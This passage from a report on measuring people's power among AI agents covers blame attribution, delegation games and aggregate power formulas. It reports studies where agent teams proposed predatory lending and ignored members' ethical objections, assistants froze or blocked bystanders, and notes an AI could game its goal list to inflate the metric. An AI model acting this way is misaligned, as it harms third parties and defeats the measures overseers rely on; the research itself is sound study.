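As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the simulation's design makes the measures more likely to agree. Every outcome is a goal, unlike on the toggle board, and the person knows what each action does, unlike with the scrambled interface. They don't claim that random tables of probabilities resemble the situations people face among AI agents. If those situations contain many irrelevant options or misleading labels, the measures could agree far less.

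### The person in the model

Individual power depends on the model of the person at least as much as on the world. Heitzig and Potham leave this model to the analyst but suggest one. With some probability, the person follows a habit, which may reflect a social norm. Otherwise they are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning they prefer actions that seem more likely to succeed but sometimes take others. They may also be wrong about what other people will do.

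In the simplest version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta q}$, where $q$ is the person's estimate of the chance of success and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose. At the working panel with $\beta=2$, the person presses the right button 71% of the time and has 1.02 bits of individual power instead of 2. In case 3, they press the button that gives the desired outcome only by mistake, about 10% of the time, and have −4.75 bits instead of minus infinity.

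In the same model, a person can have too many options. A person with $\beta=2$ has 1.09 bits with six working buttons but only 0.80 bits with sixteen, because the harm from additional mistakes outweighs the benefit of the extra buttons. Empowerment instead rises from 2.58 to 4 bits when the buttons are added. The drop in the first measure fits common experience with badly designed remote controls, but the point at which extra buttons start to do harm depends entirely on $\beta$, which the analyst has to estimate.

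A model that suits the design of an AI agent may also be wrong for measuring power. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assumed that people expect the worst action the AI agent hasn't committed to avoiding. They say they chose this assumption because it gives the agent an incentive to make commitments, not because it is realistic. Suppose a boiler agent has always obeyed the dial but has never promised to. The modelled tenant sees no reason to prefer one setting to another and picks one at random, which gives a capability of 1/2 for a warm room and 1/2 for a cold one. With $\zeta=2$, that is −1 bit of power. A real tenant who has used the dial for years turns it up and has 1 bit.

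The theorem about goal revelation bounds how much the modelled person reveals, so it too applies to the real person only to the extent that the model is accurate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a related bound that analysts can estimate from records of use, without considering what people would do to pursue goals they may not hold.

Both 2026 papers assume that people can see the whole state. In the example of the two buttons that an AI agent swaps at random every morning, a person who sees a lamp showing the day's wiring can get either outcome and has 1 bit of individual power. If the lamp is hidden, each outcome has a capability of 1/2, and with $\zeta=2$ the person has −1 bit. An analyst who includes the wiring in the state and assumes that the person sees it will report 1 bit in both cases. AI agents act mostly out of sight of the people they act for, so this assumption will tend to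 overstate what those people can achieve.

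## Tracing a person's loss of power to a group of AI agents

The measures described so far give one figure for what a person can achieve among all the AI agents around them. If that figure falls, checking the agents one at a time may not show which of them caused the fall, because agents that are harmless alone can do harm together. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the example of warehouse robots that carry large shelves. Several of these robots in a narrow corridor at once can block it for the human workers, although one alone causes no trouble.

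### Two routes to the same four outcomes

In an example made up for this report, AI agent A runs a wholesaler's website and AI agent B runs a marketplace. A shopkeeper can order any of four products through either one. If both agents refuse orders, the shop receives the first product every week.

With both routes open, the shopkeeper has 2 bits of empowerment and 2 bits of individual power, like the person at the working panel of four buttons. If only one agent closes its route, the shopkeeper orders through the other and still has 2 bits. If both close, one outcome remains and the shopkeeper has 0 bits. POWER likewise stays at 4/5 until the second route closes, then drops to 1/2.

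An analyst who starts with both routes open and tests each agent separately finds that A and B each cause a loss of 0 bits, although together they reduce the shopkeeper's power by 2 bits. If the analyst starts with both routes closed, reopening either one restores 2 bits, so the two agents seem to cause a total loss of 4 bits.

The errors change places if every order needs both agents, for example because A takes the order and B handles the payment.

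| Loss in bits | Only A refuses | Only B refuses | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both agents are needed | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Sharing out the loss

One way to divide the 2-bit loss is to follow events in order and attribute to each agent the loss that occurs when it closes its route. The division then depends entirely on which agent acted first.

| Order of closing | Charged to A | Charged to B |
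|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| B, then A | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Average of the two orders | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It is the average of what an agent adds over every possible order. Let $L(S)$ be the person's loss when the agents in the group $S$ behave as they really do and the others follow some baseline policy. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ is responsible for

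$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[L(S\cup\{i\})-L(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the agents and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before $i$. For A, this gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 bit. Because the average covers every order, it makes no difference whether the analyst closes the routes one by one or reopens them.

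The shares also reflect how much each agent contributes to the loss. If A's website sold only two of the four products, closing B's marketplace alone would reduce the person's power by 1 bit, while closing A's website alone would still not reduce it. The Shapley value would then be 0.5 bits for A and 1.5 bits for B.

However, each agent's Shapley value is also 1 bit when the shopkeeper needs both agents. In that case, persuading one agent to relent restores none of the shopkeeper's lost power, whereas with two alternative routes it restores all of it. An analyst who wants to repair the damage therefore needs to know the loss for each group of agents as well as each agent's share.

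*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways to divide blame for a team's lost reward. In one test, four agents all made the wrong choice, and the team could score only if at least $m$ of them changed their choices. A method that examined each agent separately assigned more total blame than there was loss when $m$ was 1, but none when $m$ was 2. With the Shapley value, the agents' blame always added up to the loss.

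It has a drawback as an incentive, though. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet all four of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An agent that makes no difference gets no blame.
- An agent's blame never rises when it switches to a policy that does at least as well, with the others' policies unchanged.

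Under the Shapley value, an agent can sometimes reduce its share of the responsibility for a person's lost power by behaving worse. A designer who used these shares as a training penalty would have to check that no agent could lower its penalty this way.

### The baseline and the cost

Every attribution needs a baseline policy for each agent, meaning what the agent would otherwise have done. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the agents' behaviour with the best they could have achieved. For a loss of human power, the analyst might instead suppose that an agent left its route open, or that the agent never existed. The choice between these two baselines can determine whether the analyst finds any loss. If the shopkeeper could only take the default product before A and B created the two routes, closing both leaves the shopkeeper with 2 bits less power than if the routes had stayed open, but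 no less than if the agents had never existed.

A baseline can also go out of date. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's loss against what they could have attained at the start with no AI adviser. The paper acknowledges that this baseline stays fixed while people's unassisted skills decline from disuse.

The formula requires calculating the person's power for every possible group of agents. With $n$ agents there are $2^n$ groups, so two agents require 4 calculations and twenty require over a million. Rustagi and Saisubramanian classify the Shapley value as impractical for a few hundred agents. An analyst can estimate it from a random sample of orders, and the agents' shares in each sampled order still add up to the whole loss. If all the agents are interchangeable copies, the person's power depends only on how many of them close their routes, so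 $n+1$ calculations are enough.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's own method needs less computation. For each agent, it calculates how much the penalty for a joint side effect could fall if only that agent changed what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. It then scales these reductions so that they add up to the joint penalty. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and the warehouse problem took about 12 minutes with 100 robots. In a test with two real robots, 40% of states had side effects when there was no attempt to reduce them. The version of the method that generalised to new situations cut this to 10%, while a rival method that treated the other robot as part of the environment raised it to 47%.

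The method that needs less computation divides blame more evenly. When A sells only two products, it would assign about 0.86 bits to A and 1.14 to B, compared with Shapley values of 0.5 and 1.5. Its formula assigns some blame even to an agent that could have changed nothing. In the experiments, the designers also set the penalties in advance, and nobody calculated what the human workers could still do.

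### Absolute and relative loss

The calculation so far leaves out the agents' own power. Suppose both routes stay open, so the shopkeeper keeps 2 bits, while the number of outcomes each agent can bring about rises from 4 to 1,024, or from 2 bits to 10. The shopkeeper has as much power as before, but much less relative to the agents. An analyst can measure the agents' power in the same way as the shopkeeper's. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Song and colleagues have already used empowerment to measure the power of language-model agents.

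The case for tracking absolute power is that it describes what the person can do. Bales's argument about power-to implies that an agent can gain power without anyone losing it, but a relative measure would record a loss whenever anyone's software improved. It would also record a gain if the shopkeeper fell to 1 bit and the agents fell even further. The size of a relative loss also depends on the unit. The shopkeeper's share of the three parties' total falls from 33% to 9% if the analyst adds up bits, but to 0.2% if the analyst adds up outcomes.

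Relative power matters when people and agents compete. Someone bidding for a shop lease against one equally good bidder wins half the time, but against 99 equally good AI agents they win one time in a hundred, even though their own abilities are the same. This counts as a loss of absolute power if the goal family includes winning the lease, but not if it contains only the four products. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

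If the goal family contains only private goals, an absolute measure could also stay high during what Bales calls disenfranchisement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a separate 0-to-1 scale for human influence, but acknowledges that a single score does not show how influence is distributed among people.

Tracking what the agents could do to the person is also useful. After A closes its route, the shopkeeper still has 2 bits of power, but B alone can now take them away. Neither the shopkeeper's power nor A's Shapley value shows this dependence on B while B's route stays open.

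### What one agent could do to another

An earlier line of work measured this kind of dependence among AI agents. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, were concerned that agents trained only for team reward might form an efficient assembly line that stops if any one of them fails. They defined agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ as the reward that $i$ would lose if $j$ did the worst it could to $i$ for a single step:

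$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s)=\mathbb{E}[U_i\mid \text{all follow their policies}]-\min_{a_j}\mathbb{E}[U_i\mid j\text{ plays }a_j\text{ now}],$$

where $U_i$ is $i$'s total reward from state $s$ onwards. Everyone follows their usual policy again after that step.

Li and Dennis then subtracted $\lambda$ times this power from the reward. In their simplest game, a player chooses between a safe action that earns 2 and a risky action that can earn 3 but lets the opponent reduce it to 0. The risky action is worth $3-3\lambda$ after the penalty, so a player with $\lambda$ above 1/3 prefers the safe one. They proved that, for any $\lambda$, there is a set of policies in which every agent makes the best trade-off in every state, given what the others do.

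The simpler of two training methods occasionally replaces a partner's action with a hostile one, so that the agent learns to cope. The other computes the power penalty at every step, which requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and test a different action. The tests took place in a simulated kitchen where two agents cook soup. Sharing the middle pot is faster, but it lets either agent spoil the other's soup with a wrong ingredient. In a second version, a wrong ingredient causes an explosion that subtracts 100,000 points. In this table, power is the total over a run.

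| | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Kitchen, hostile actions in training | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Kitchen, penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, hostile actions in training | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion, penalty at every step | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

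The penalty at every step removed nearly all the danger of an explosion and reduced the reward by about a tenth. Occasional hostile actions did not have this effect, because with a weight as small as 0.0001 the agents hardly ever encountered one. The figures are averages of five runs, and the large ones varied widely between runs.

This has three weaknesses as a measure of what agents could do to a person. It considers one hostile agent at a time, so it gives A and B no power while both of the shopkeeper's routes are open. With more than two players, Li and Dennis average over the others, so an agent that could ruin the shopkeeper would look a hundredth as dangerous among 99 harmless ones as it would alone. Li and Dennis left the choice of average to future work. The measure also drops to zero once both routes have closed, because neither agent can make things worse, so a low score can mean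 either that the shopkeeper is safe or that both routes are already gone.

Unequal power still harms groups of language-model agents. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of four agents shared a resource, and adding a dominant agent cut the survival rate by an average of 64.9% across eleven models. No people took part in either study.

### Delegation games

A model that includes the people must represent their interests separately from those of the agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses games played by AI agents on behalf of $n$ people, called principals, who have one agent each. Each outcome has a value for the agent and a possibly different value for its principal.

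In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on its road scores 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both choose the same road, each scores 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If one took the beach road instead, the average would be 4. Even if each car's scores match its passenger's preferences exactly, the passengers do worse on average than they could, although neither car has disobeyed anyone.

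Sourbut and colleagues separate four ways in which delegation can go well or badly, each on a scale that reaches 1 at its best.

- **Individual alignment** measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, after putting both on a common scale. It is 0 for opposite preferences.
- **Individual capability** measures how close the agent comes to its best possible response to the others. An agent that gets 90% of the way from its worst response to its best scores 0.9.
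- **Collective alignment** measures how close each agent's preferences are to the welfare of the whole group, which is the average of everyone's utility. Agents with stronger preferences count for more.
- **Collective capability** measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents manage to close. The two cars score 0 when both take the motorway and 1 when they split up.

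Their main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare can fall below its maximum:

$$\text{welfare loss}\;\le\;\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i(1-\text{IA}^i)\;+\;r^*\Big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\text{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\Big]+R.$$

The first term comes from agents that want something different from their principals. $\text{IA}^i$ is individual alignment, $\hat m^i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how the analyst measures differences in preferences. In the second term, $w_\star$ is the best welfare the agents could reach, $w_0$ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst welfare when they also make individual mistakes. CC is collective capability, and $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder $R$ can be zero if all the agents have the same preferences, or if every agent's preferences differ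 in strength from its principal's by the same factor.

If the passengers and cars have identical preferences and the cars make no mistakes, only the cooperation term remains. It equals (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which is the welfare the passengers lose. Collective alignment appears in a separate limit on the gap between the best possible outcome and an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite.

Sourbut and colleagues show in theory that checking each person's agent separately is not enough. The principals can lose almost the entire possible range of welfare even when every agent is perfectly aligned and individually capable and the agents' preferences are nearly the same. This is difficult to test for in practice. In simulations, they could estimate alignment from records of outcomes and payoffs much more easily than capability, because what agents did is little evidence of what they could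 have done. To estimate capability, they had to see the agents act both alone and together.

Loss of welfare is different from loss of power. The principals in this model take no actions, so they have 0 bits of empowerment however well things go. A passenger whose car ignores every instruction but always takes the road they prefer loses no welfare but has no control. A shopkeeper with both routes open may order the wrong product and lose welfare while keeping 2 bits of power. Welfare depends on what people want now, while a measure of power covers a whole family of goals. As future work, Sourbut and colleagues list games in which principals also act, which would let an analyst compute both welfare and power.

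### Teams of agents that behave worse than one

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, researchers at Anthropic (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour by single language-model agents carries over to teams. They gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team built from the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal for a situation based on a real enforcement action by a US agency. In the other two, an AI team wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers scored each result for business success and for ethics, which in the consultancy tasks meant compliance with Anthropic's published principles for its models.

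With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average. One task asked how a regional bank could make more money from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report scores of 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics for the single agent, and 0.8 and 0.35 for the team.

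Single agents refused more often, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters also judged 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. They found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents assigned narrow tasks, such as searching the web or making financial projections, completed them without considering the proposal's purpose. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. An inspector who read only the search agent's work would have found little to object to.

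The effect varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, though one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team. Varying the consultancy's structure and its size, from 3 to 16 agents, made little difference.

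The study did not measure human power. Its ethics rubric includes personal freedoms, but a grader's score for a proposal doesn't measure any borrower's chance of attaining their goals. The refinancing offers could plausibly make it harder for borrowers to get out of debt, and an analyst could estimate their chance of getting out with and without the team's plan.

### Human influence as AI agents are added

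No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked a person's power, by any of these measures, as the number of AI agents around them grows. Much recent work on larger groups addresses other questions, such as which model's view a mixed population of AI agents adopts (*Who Is the Influencer?*, 2026). *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence on people working with AI comes from settings with one user and one system, and that few experiments examine how one person's AI assistance changes the prospects of others.

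The closest experiment concerns influence over a shared vocabulary. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, participants worked in random pairs and then saw their partner's description and how similar it was to their own. AI agents made up 0% to 75% of a group.

On a scale where identical descriptions score 1, agreement was 0.695 with no agents. It rose by 8% when one participant in eight was an agent, fell by 23% when a third were, and recovered to 0.725 when 75% were. When agents made up a third or more of the participants, people moved towards the agents' initial wording more than agents moved towards the people's. At 75%, agents accounted for all of the measured influence on the concepts in the final descriptions, and people agreed with those descriptions less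 than they did when agents were rare.

Chen and colleagues also report that agents contributed 60.7% of the final vocabulary when they made up a third of the group. Their method adjusts for group size, so equal influence per head would give 50% rather than a third. The effect also depends on the model. When agents using a weaker model made up the same proportion of the group, agreement returned to 0.725 and the agents had less influence on the concepts.

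These results show people losing relative influence over one shared outcome, in a game with nothing at stake. Every group had 24 members, so each added agent replaced a person, and only six people were left when agents made up 75% of the group. An experiment on power would keep the same people, randomly assign each person goals, and record how often they achieve them as more agents join.

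## Combining the power of several people into one figure

Most AI agents work for a particular person, and helping that person can reduce someone else's power. To judge the overall effect, an analyst has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Simulations suggest that such losses are common, and the formulas for weighing them differ sharply in how much each person's power counts.

### Help for one person at another's expense

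*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies these losses in a set of small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Their earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, first raised the problem for caregiving, where a robot might try to increase a patient's general autonomy in a room shared with other caregivers and relatives. The latest version of the work, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, reports the tests described here.

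Each world is a grid with walls, movable boxes and three players: a user, a bystander, and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal somewhere else. Both plan their routes well, but neither learns to anticipate the assistant.

The assistant learns by trial and error over 1.25 million steps, and the researchers compared two objectives for it, neither of which includes the bystander. Under empowerment maximisation, its reward is the user's "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between the user's actions and the user's position three steps later. Effective empowerment is calculated for one fixed way of acting, whereas empowerment proper is the maximum over all ways of acting. The researchers estimated effective empowerment by trying each first move equally often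 and then letting everyone move at random. Under goal inference, the assistant's reward depends on helping the user reach the square the user wants.

Let $E_B(s)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment in state $s$. The bystander's total under an assistant policy $\pi_A$, and the disempowerment that the assistant causes, are

$$J_B(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t E_B(s_t)\Big],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A).$$

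The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an assistant that acts at random. The researchers generated 100 layouts on a five-by-five grid for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
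| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 56% therefore applies only to assistants that maximise the user's empowerment. For assistants that use goal inference, the range is 49% to 96%. The difference between the objectives could be due to chance for the two assistants that must stand next to a box, but it is highly significant for the other two.

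Bystanders lost influence in several ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stayed in it. A third, which could freeze people, froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that, under goal inference, the bystander's movements are noise that gets in the user's way, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gives the assistant less reason to freeze the bystander.

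More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, including some that do not harm the bystander.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* also proves a sufficient condition for disempowerment. Suppose some actions help the user but each reduce the bystander's long-run total by at least $\delta_B$. If the assistant chooses these actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a total of $\eta$ over the states it visits, the bystander loses at least $\eta\delta_B$. The bystander is then worse off overall unless gains from other actions make up for this loss. The theorem mostly adds up losses, and doesn't predict which assistants will choose such actions.

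The percentages show how often bystanders lost any power, not how much they lost. An assistant that was as likely to raise a bystander's power as to lower it would score about 50%. The generator also boxes the user in at the start of every layout, so the rates are not estimates for real homes or offices.

Using a random assistant as the baseline also affects what counts as disempowerment. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box, but the bystander lost no power compared with having no assistant.

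### What joint empowerment repaired

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues proposed this in 2020 to help agents coordinate. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports a test of this reward in 110 further layouts, where players had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts.

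The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander collected significantly more reward and the user significantly less. In a layout that the researchers examined in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

The researchers gave both people equal weight but see no ground truth that would justify this or any other weighting. They also point out that the assistant has to know which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are many.

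A plain sum can also favour domination. In the pendulum experiment by Shah and colleagues, for example, the sum goes up whenever the stronger agent gains more by holding the weaker one down than the weaker one loses.

### Sum, minimum and a rule in between

The opposite of a plain sum is the minimum, which counts only the person with the least power. Heitzig and Potham propose a rule between these two, using individual power, their measure of a person's chances of attaining a whole family of goals. If person $h$ has $I_h$ bits of individual power, present aggregate human power is

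$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The positive parameter $\xi$ (xi) sets how much extra weight goes to people with little power, and is 1 here unless stated otherwise. The term $2^{-I_h}$ is then 1 divided by the effective number of goals the person can attain, so the term is 1/4 for someone with 2 bits of power.

Two people with 2 bits each contribute 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so $P=-\log_2\tfrac12=1$. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, they contribute 1/16 + 1 = 17/16, so $P$ is about −0.09. Adding the bits directly gives 4 in both cases.

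| Power of two people | Sum | Minimum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 4 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0 bits and 0 bits | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Unlike the minimum, $P$ distinguishes between the last two rows. With $n$ people, $P$ is never above the minimum and at most $\log_2 n$ bits below it. If $\xi$ is very large, $P$ depends almost entirely on the person with the least power.

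$P$ can fall when power becomes more concentrated, even if the total stays the same. Suppose ten people have 4 bits each, and then nine drop to 2 bits while the tenth rises to 22. The total is still 40 bits, but $P$ falls from 0.68 to about −1.17.

### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive $P$ from eight axioms. Five carry over from individual power, with people in place of goals. They cover neutrality, continuous increase, the irrelevance of anyone whose power is the same in both situations, delays that affect everyone equally, and (for a single person only) the adding up of power over unconnected matters. The other three are specific to comparisons between people:

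- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. They call this disempowerment focus.
- Moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases aggregate power, as long as the giver doesn't end up with less than the receiver.
- When two people are equally powerful, no gain to one can make up for some losses to the other.

The first three carried-over axioms and disempowerment focus imply that each person contributes a separate term to a sum. Given the axiom about delays, that term can take three forms: it can grow exponentially with the person's bits, grow linearly, as in a plain sum, or approach a ceiling, as $-2^{-\xi I_h}$ does. Heitzig and Potham's proof excludes the first two forms using either the axiom about moving bits or the one about limited trade-offs. The axiom about unconnected matters then gives the logarithm.

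But disempowerment focus already excludes those two forms, because both let a very powerful person's contribution grow without limit. Each of the three listed axioms therefore rules out the plain sum by itself.

The axiom about moving bits is much stronger than an ordinary objection to inequality, because a bit is worth more options to a powerful person. Moving one bit from someone with 16 options to someone with one option takes eight options from the first person and gives the second person one more. The plain sum of bits already favours a weaker form of equality. If the first person instead gives up one option and the second gains one, they have 15 and 2, and the sum rises from 4 to 4.9 bits.

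Heitzig and Potham note in their 2025 version that at $\xi=1$, taking one of many options from someone could be offset only by giving at least two to a person with equally many options, or at least five to a person with twice as many. For example, if someone with 20 options loses one, someone with 40 would have to gain five. Under the plain sum, three would be enough.

### Taking someone's last choice

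Suppose $k+1$ people each have 1 bit of power, the choice between two goals, and $k$ is at most $2^\xi-1$. Heitzig and Potham prove as a corollary that if one of them loses that bit, no increase in the power of the other $k$ can make up for it.

With $\xi=1$, this covers one other person. Two people with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so $P$ is 0. If one of them loses their last bit, that person alone contributes 1. The other person's contribution shrinks as they gain power but never reaches zero, so $P$ stays below 0 even if the other person can attain a million goals.

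This protection can fail with three people. If they start with 1 bit each, the contributions total 3/2. If one then drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/4, so $P$ increases. Two people's gains can therefore outweigh the loss of a third person's last choice. The corollary also doesn't apply if the other person starts with 0 bits. For example, $P$ increases if one person falls from 1 bit to 0 while the other rises from 0 bits to 2.

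Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their inequality aversion may seem extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. People usually think a right holds however many others would benefit from breaking it. Protecting one person's last bit against gains by everyone else in a population of eight billion would require a $\xi$ of about 33, which would make the formula almost the same as the minimum. At $\xi=1$, the formula gives the last bit a lot of weight, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh it, so the protection is weaker than a right.

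### Why the powerful count for so little

Heitzig and Potham want a disempowerment focus because they mainly worry about people losing power. They don't want the most powerful people to have much weight in the combined figure, and they suggest reading a negative $P$ as an amount of disempowerment. If AI systems make a few people extremely powerful, those people's gains should not hide everyone else's losses. Harm that powerful people do still counts, because it reduces what others can attain.

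Giving so little weight to people with a lot of power also hides real losses. Suppose one person has 2 bits of power and another drops from 20 bits to 10, or from about a million attainable goals to about a thousand. $P$ falls by less than 0.006 bits. If a society starts with a lot of power overall but some people are already badly off, the early stages of a decline will be hard to see in $P$. An analyst looking for gradual disempowerment should therefore report the distribution of individual power alongside $P$.

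People with very little power can also have an overwhelming claim on resources. Raising someone from 0 bits to 0.1 bits increases $P$ more than any gain at all for someone who already has 4 bits. This is easy to accept if the 0.1 bits costs little, but some people would prefer less extreme weights if it took most of a city's budget. A smaller $\xi$ makes the weights less extreme, but Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that $\xi$ be positive.

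### Comparing bits between people

Any rule that combines several people's power assumes that the figures are comparable. Economists have long had trouble comparing utility between people, because it has no natural unit. Heitzig and Potham reply that capability has a natural range from 0 to 1, because it is a discounted probability. They argue that this range avoids the problem of "utility monsters", whose utility is unbounded and would dominate any total.

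This is a good answer for a single goal. If one tenant has a 70% chance of getting a warm room and another has a 40% chance, the two figures are on the same scale. But individual power also depends on how many variants of each goal the analyst lists, as with the shades of grey paint. Suppose two tenants can each attain four goals, but the analyst splits each of one tenant's goals into four equally attainable variants. That tenant's power rises from 2 bits to 4, although nothing in their life has changed.

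The longer list has a perverse effect on $P$. It makes the tenant who has it look more powerful, so their share of the total weight drops from a half to a fifth, and an AI system that raised $P$ would give priority to the other tenant. The plain sum is less fragile because the longer list adds 2 bits to the tenant's figure in every situation, which doesn't change how the sum ranks situations. The minimum has the same weakness as $P$, because it also depends on who has more power and not only on how much each person gains or loses.

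Using the same list for everyone removes this distortion, but it doesn't make the models of the people comparable. Suppose two people can each attain 16 goals in one step, and the analyst gives one a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2 for reliability, their power is about 3.7 bits and 2 bits, respectively. The second person gets over three times as much weight only because the analyst assumed they were less patient.

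Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fear that an AI system might game its goal family. With several people, such a system would gain most by adding goal variants to the list of whoever has the least power. A few extra variants would raise $P$ substantially without helping anyone.

### Who counts

$P$ also requires a list of the people it covers. An assistant that serves only its user in effect uses a list of one person, and Disempower-Grid shows that someone left off the list can lose power.

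$P$ depends on how many people are on the list. If $n$ people have 2 bits each, $P$ is $2-\log_2 n$, which is 1 for two people, 0 for four and about −8 for a thousand. Adding anyone with finite power lowers $P$, however much power they have. If the list is fixed, an AI system gains nothing from a death, because the dead person stays on the list with little or no power. But if people can be removed or added, removing the powerless person from a pair with 4 and 0 bits would raise $P$ from −0.09 to 4, and every birth would lower it. A plain sum has the opposite bias, since it rises with every additional person who has any power.

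If everyone has the same power, adding $\log_2 n$ to $P$ gives a figure that doesn't change as the population grows. But removing the powerless person would still raise the adjusted figure from 0.91 to 4, and the adjustment violates disempowerment focus.

Heitzig and Potham expect that applying the measure to very large settings will raise questions about population ethics and about who counts as human. They compare these to similar questions in welfare theory, and in the 2025 version they add that any other approach to alignment would face them too. That is a fair reply about who counts as human, but it is less convincing about population size, because the preference for smaller populations comes from this formula. Until someone resolves this, analysts should use $P$ only to compare situations with the same people in them.

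### What groups can do together

People often have power as a group that none of them has alone. Suppose ten workers can get a pay rise by striking, but only if all ten take part. Each has one of two goals, "pay goes up" or "pay stays the same", and is equally likely to have either. A worker who is content with the present pay only has to keep working. A worker who wants more pay needs the other nine to strike too, which has a probability of 1/512. Each worker's individual power is therefore very close to 0 bits.

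Then the employer installs AI agents that can do all the work, and the strike stops being a threat. Each worker's individual power falls by about 0.000005 bits, and so does $P$. But the ten workers together could previously choose either outcome, which is 1 bit of power, and now they have none. Boycotts and votes also depend on many people acting together, so this is a serious gap in any measure that adds up individuals' power.

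In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest an alternative that defines a group's collective power by how well its members could attain shared goals if they pursued them together. $P$ would then combine the collective power of every possible group, including groups of one.

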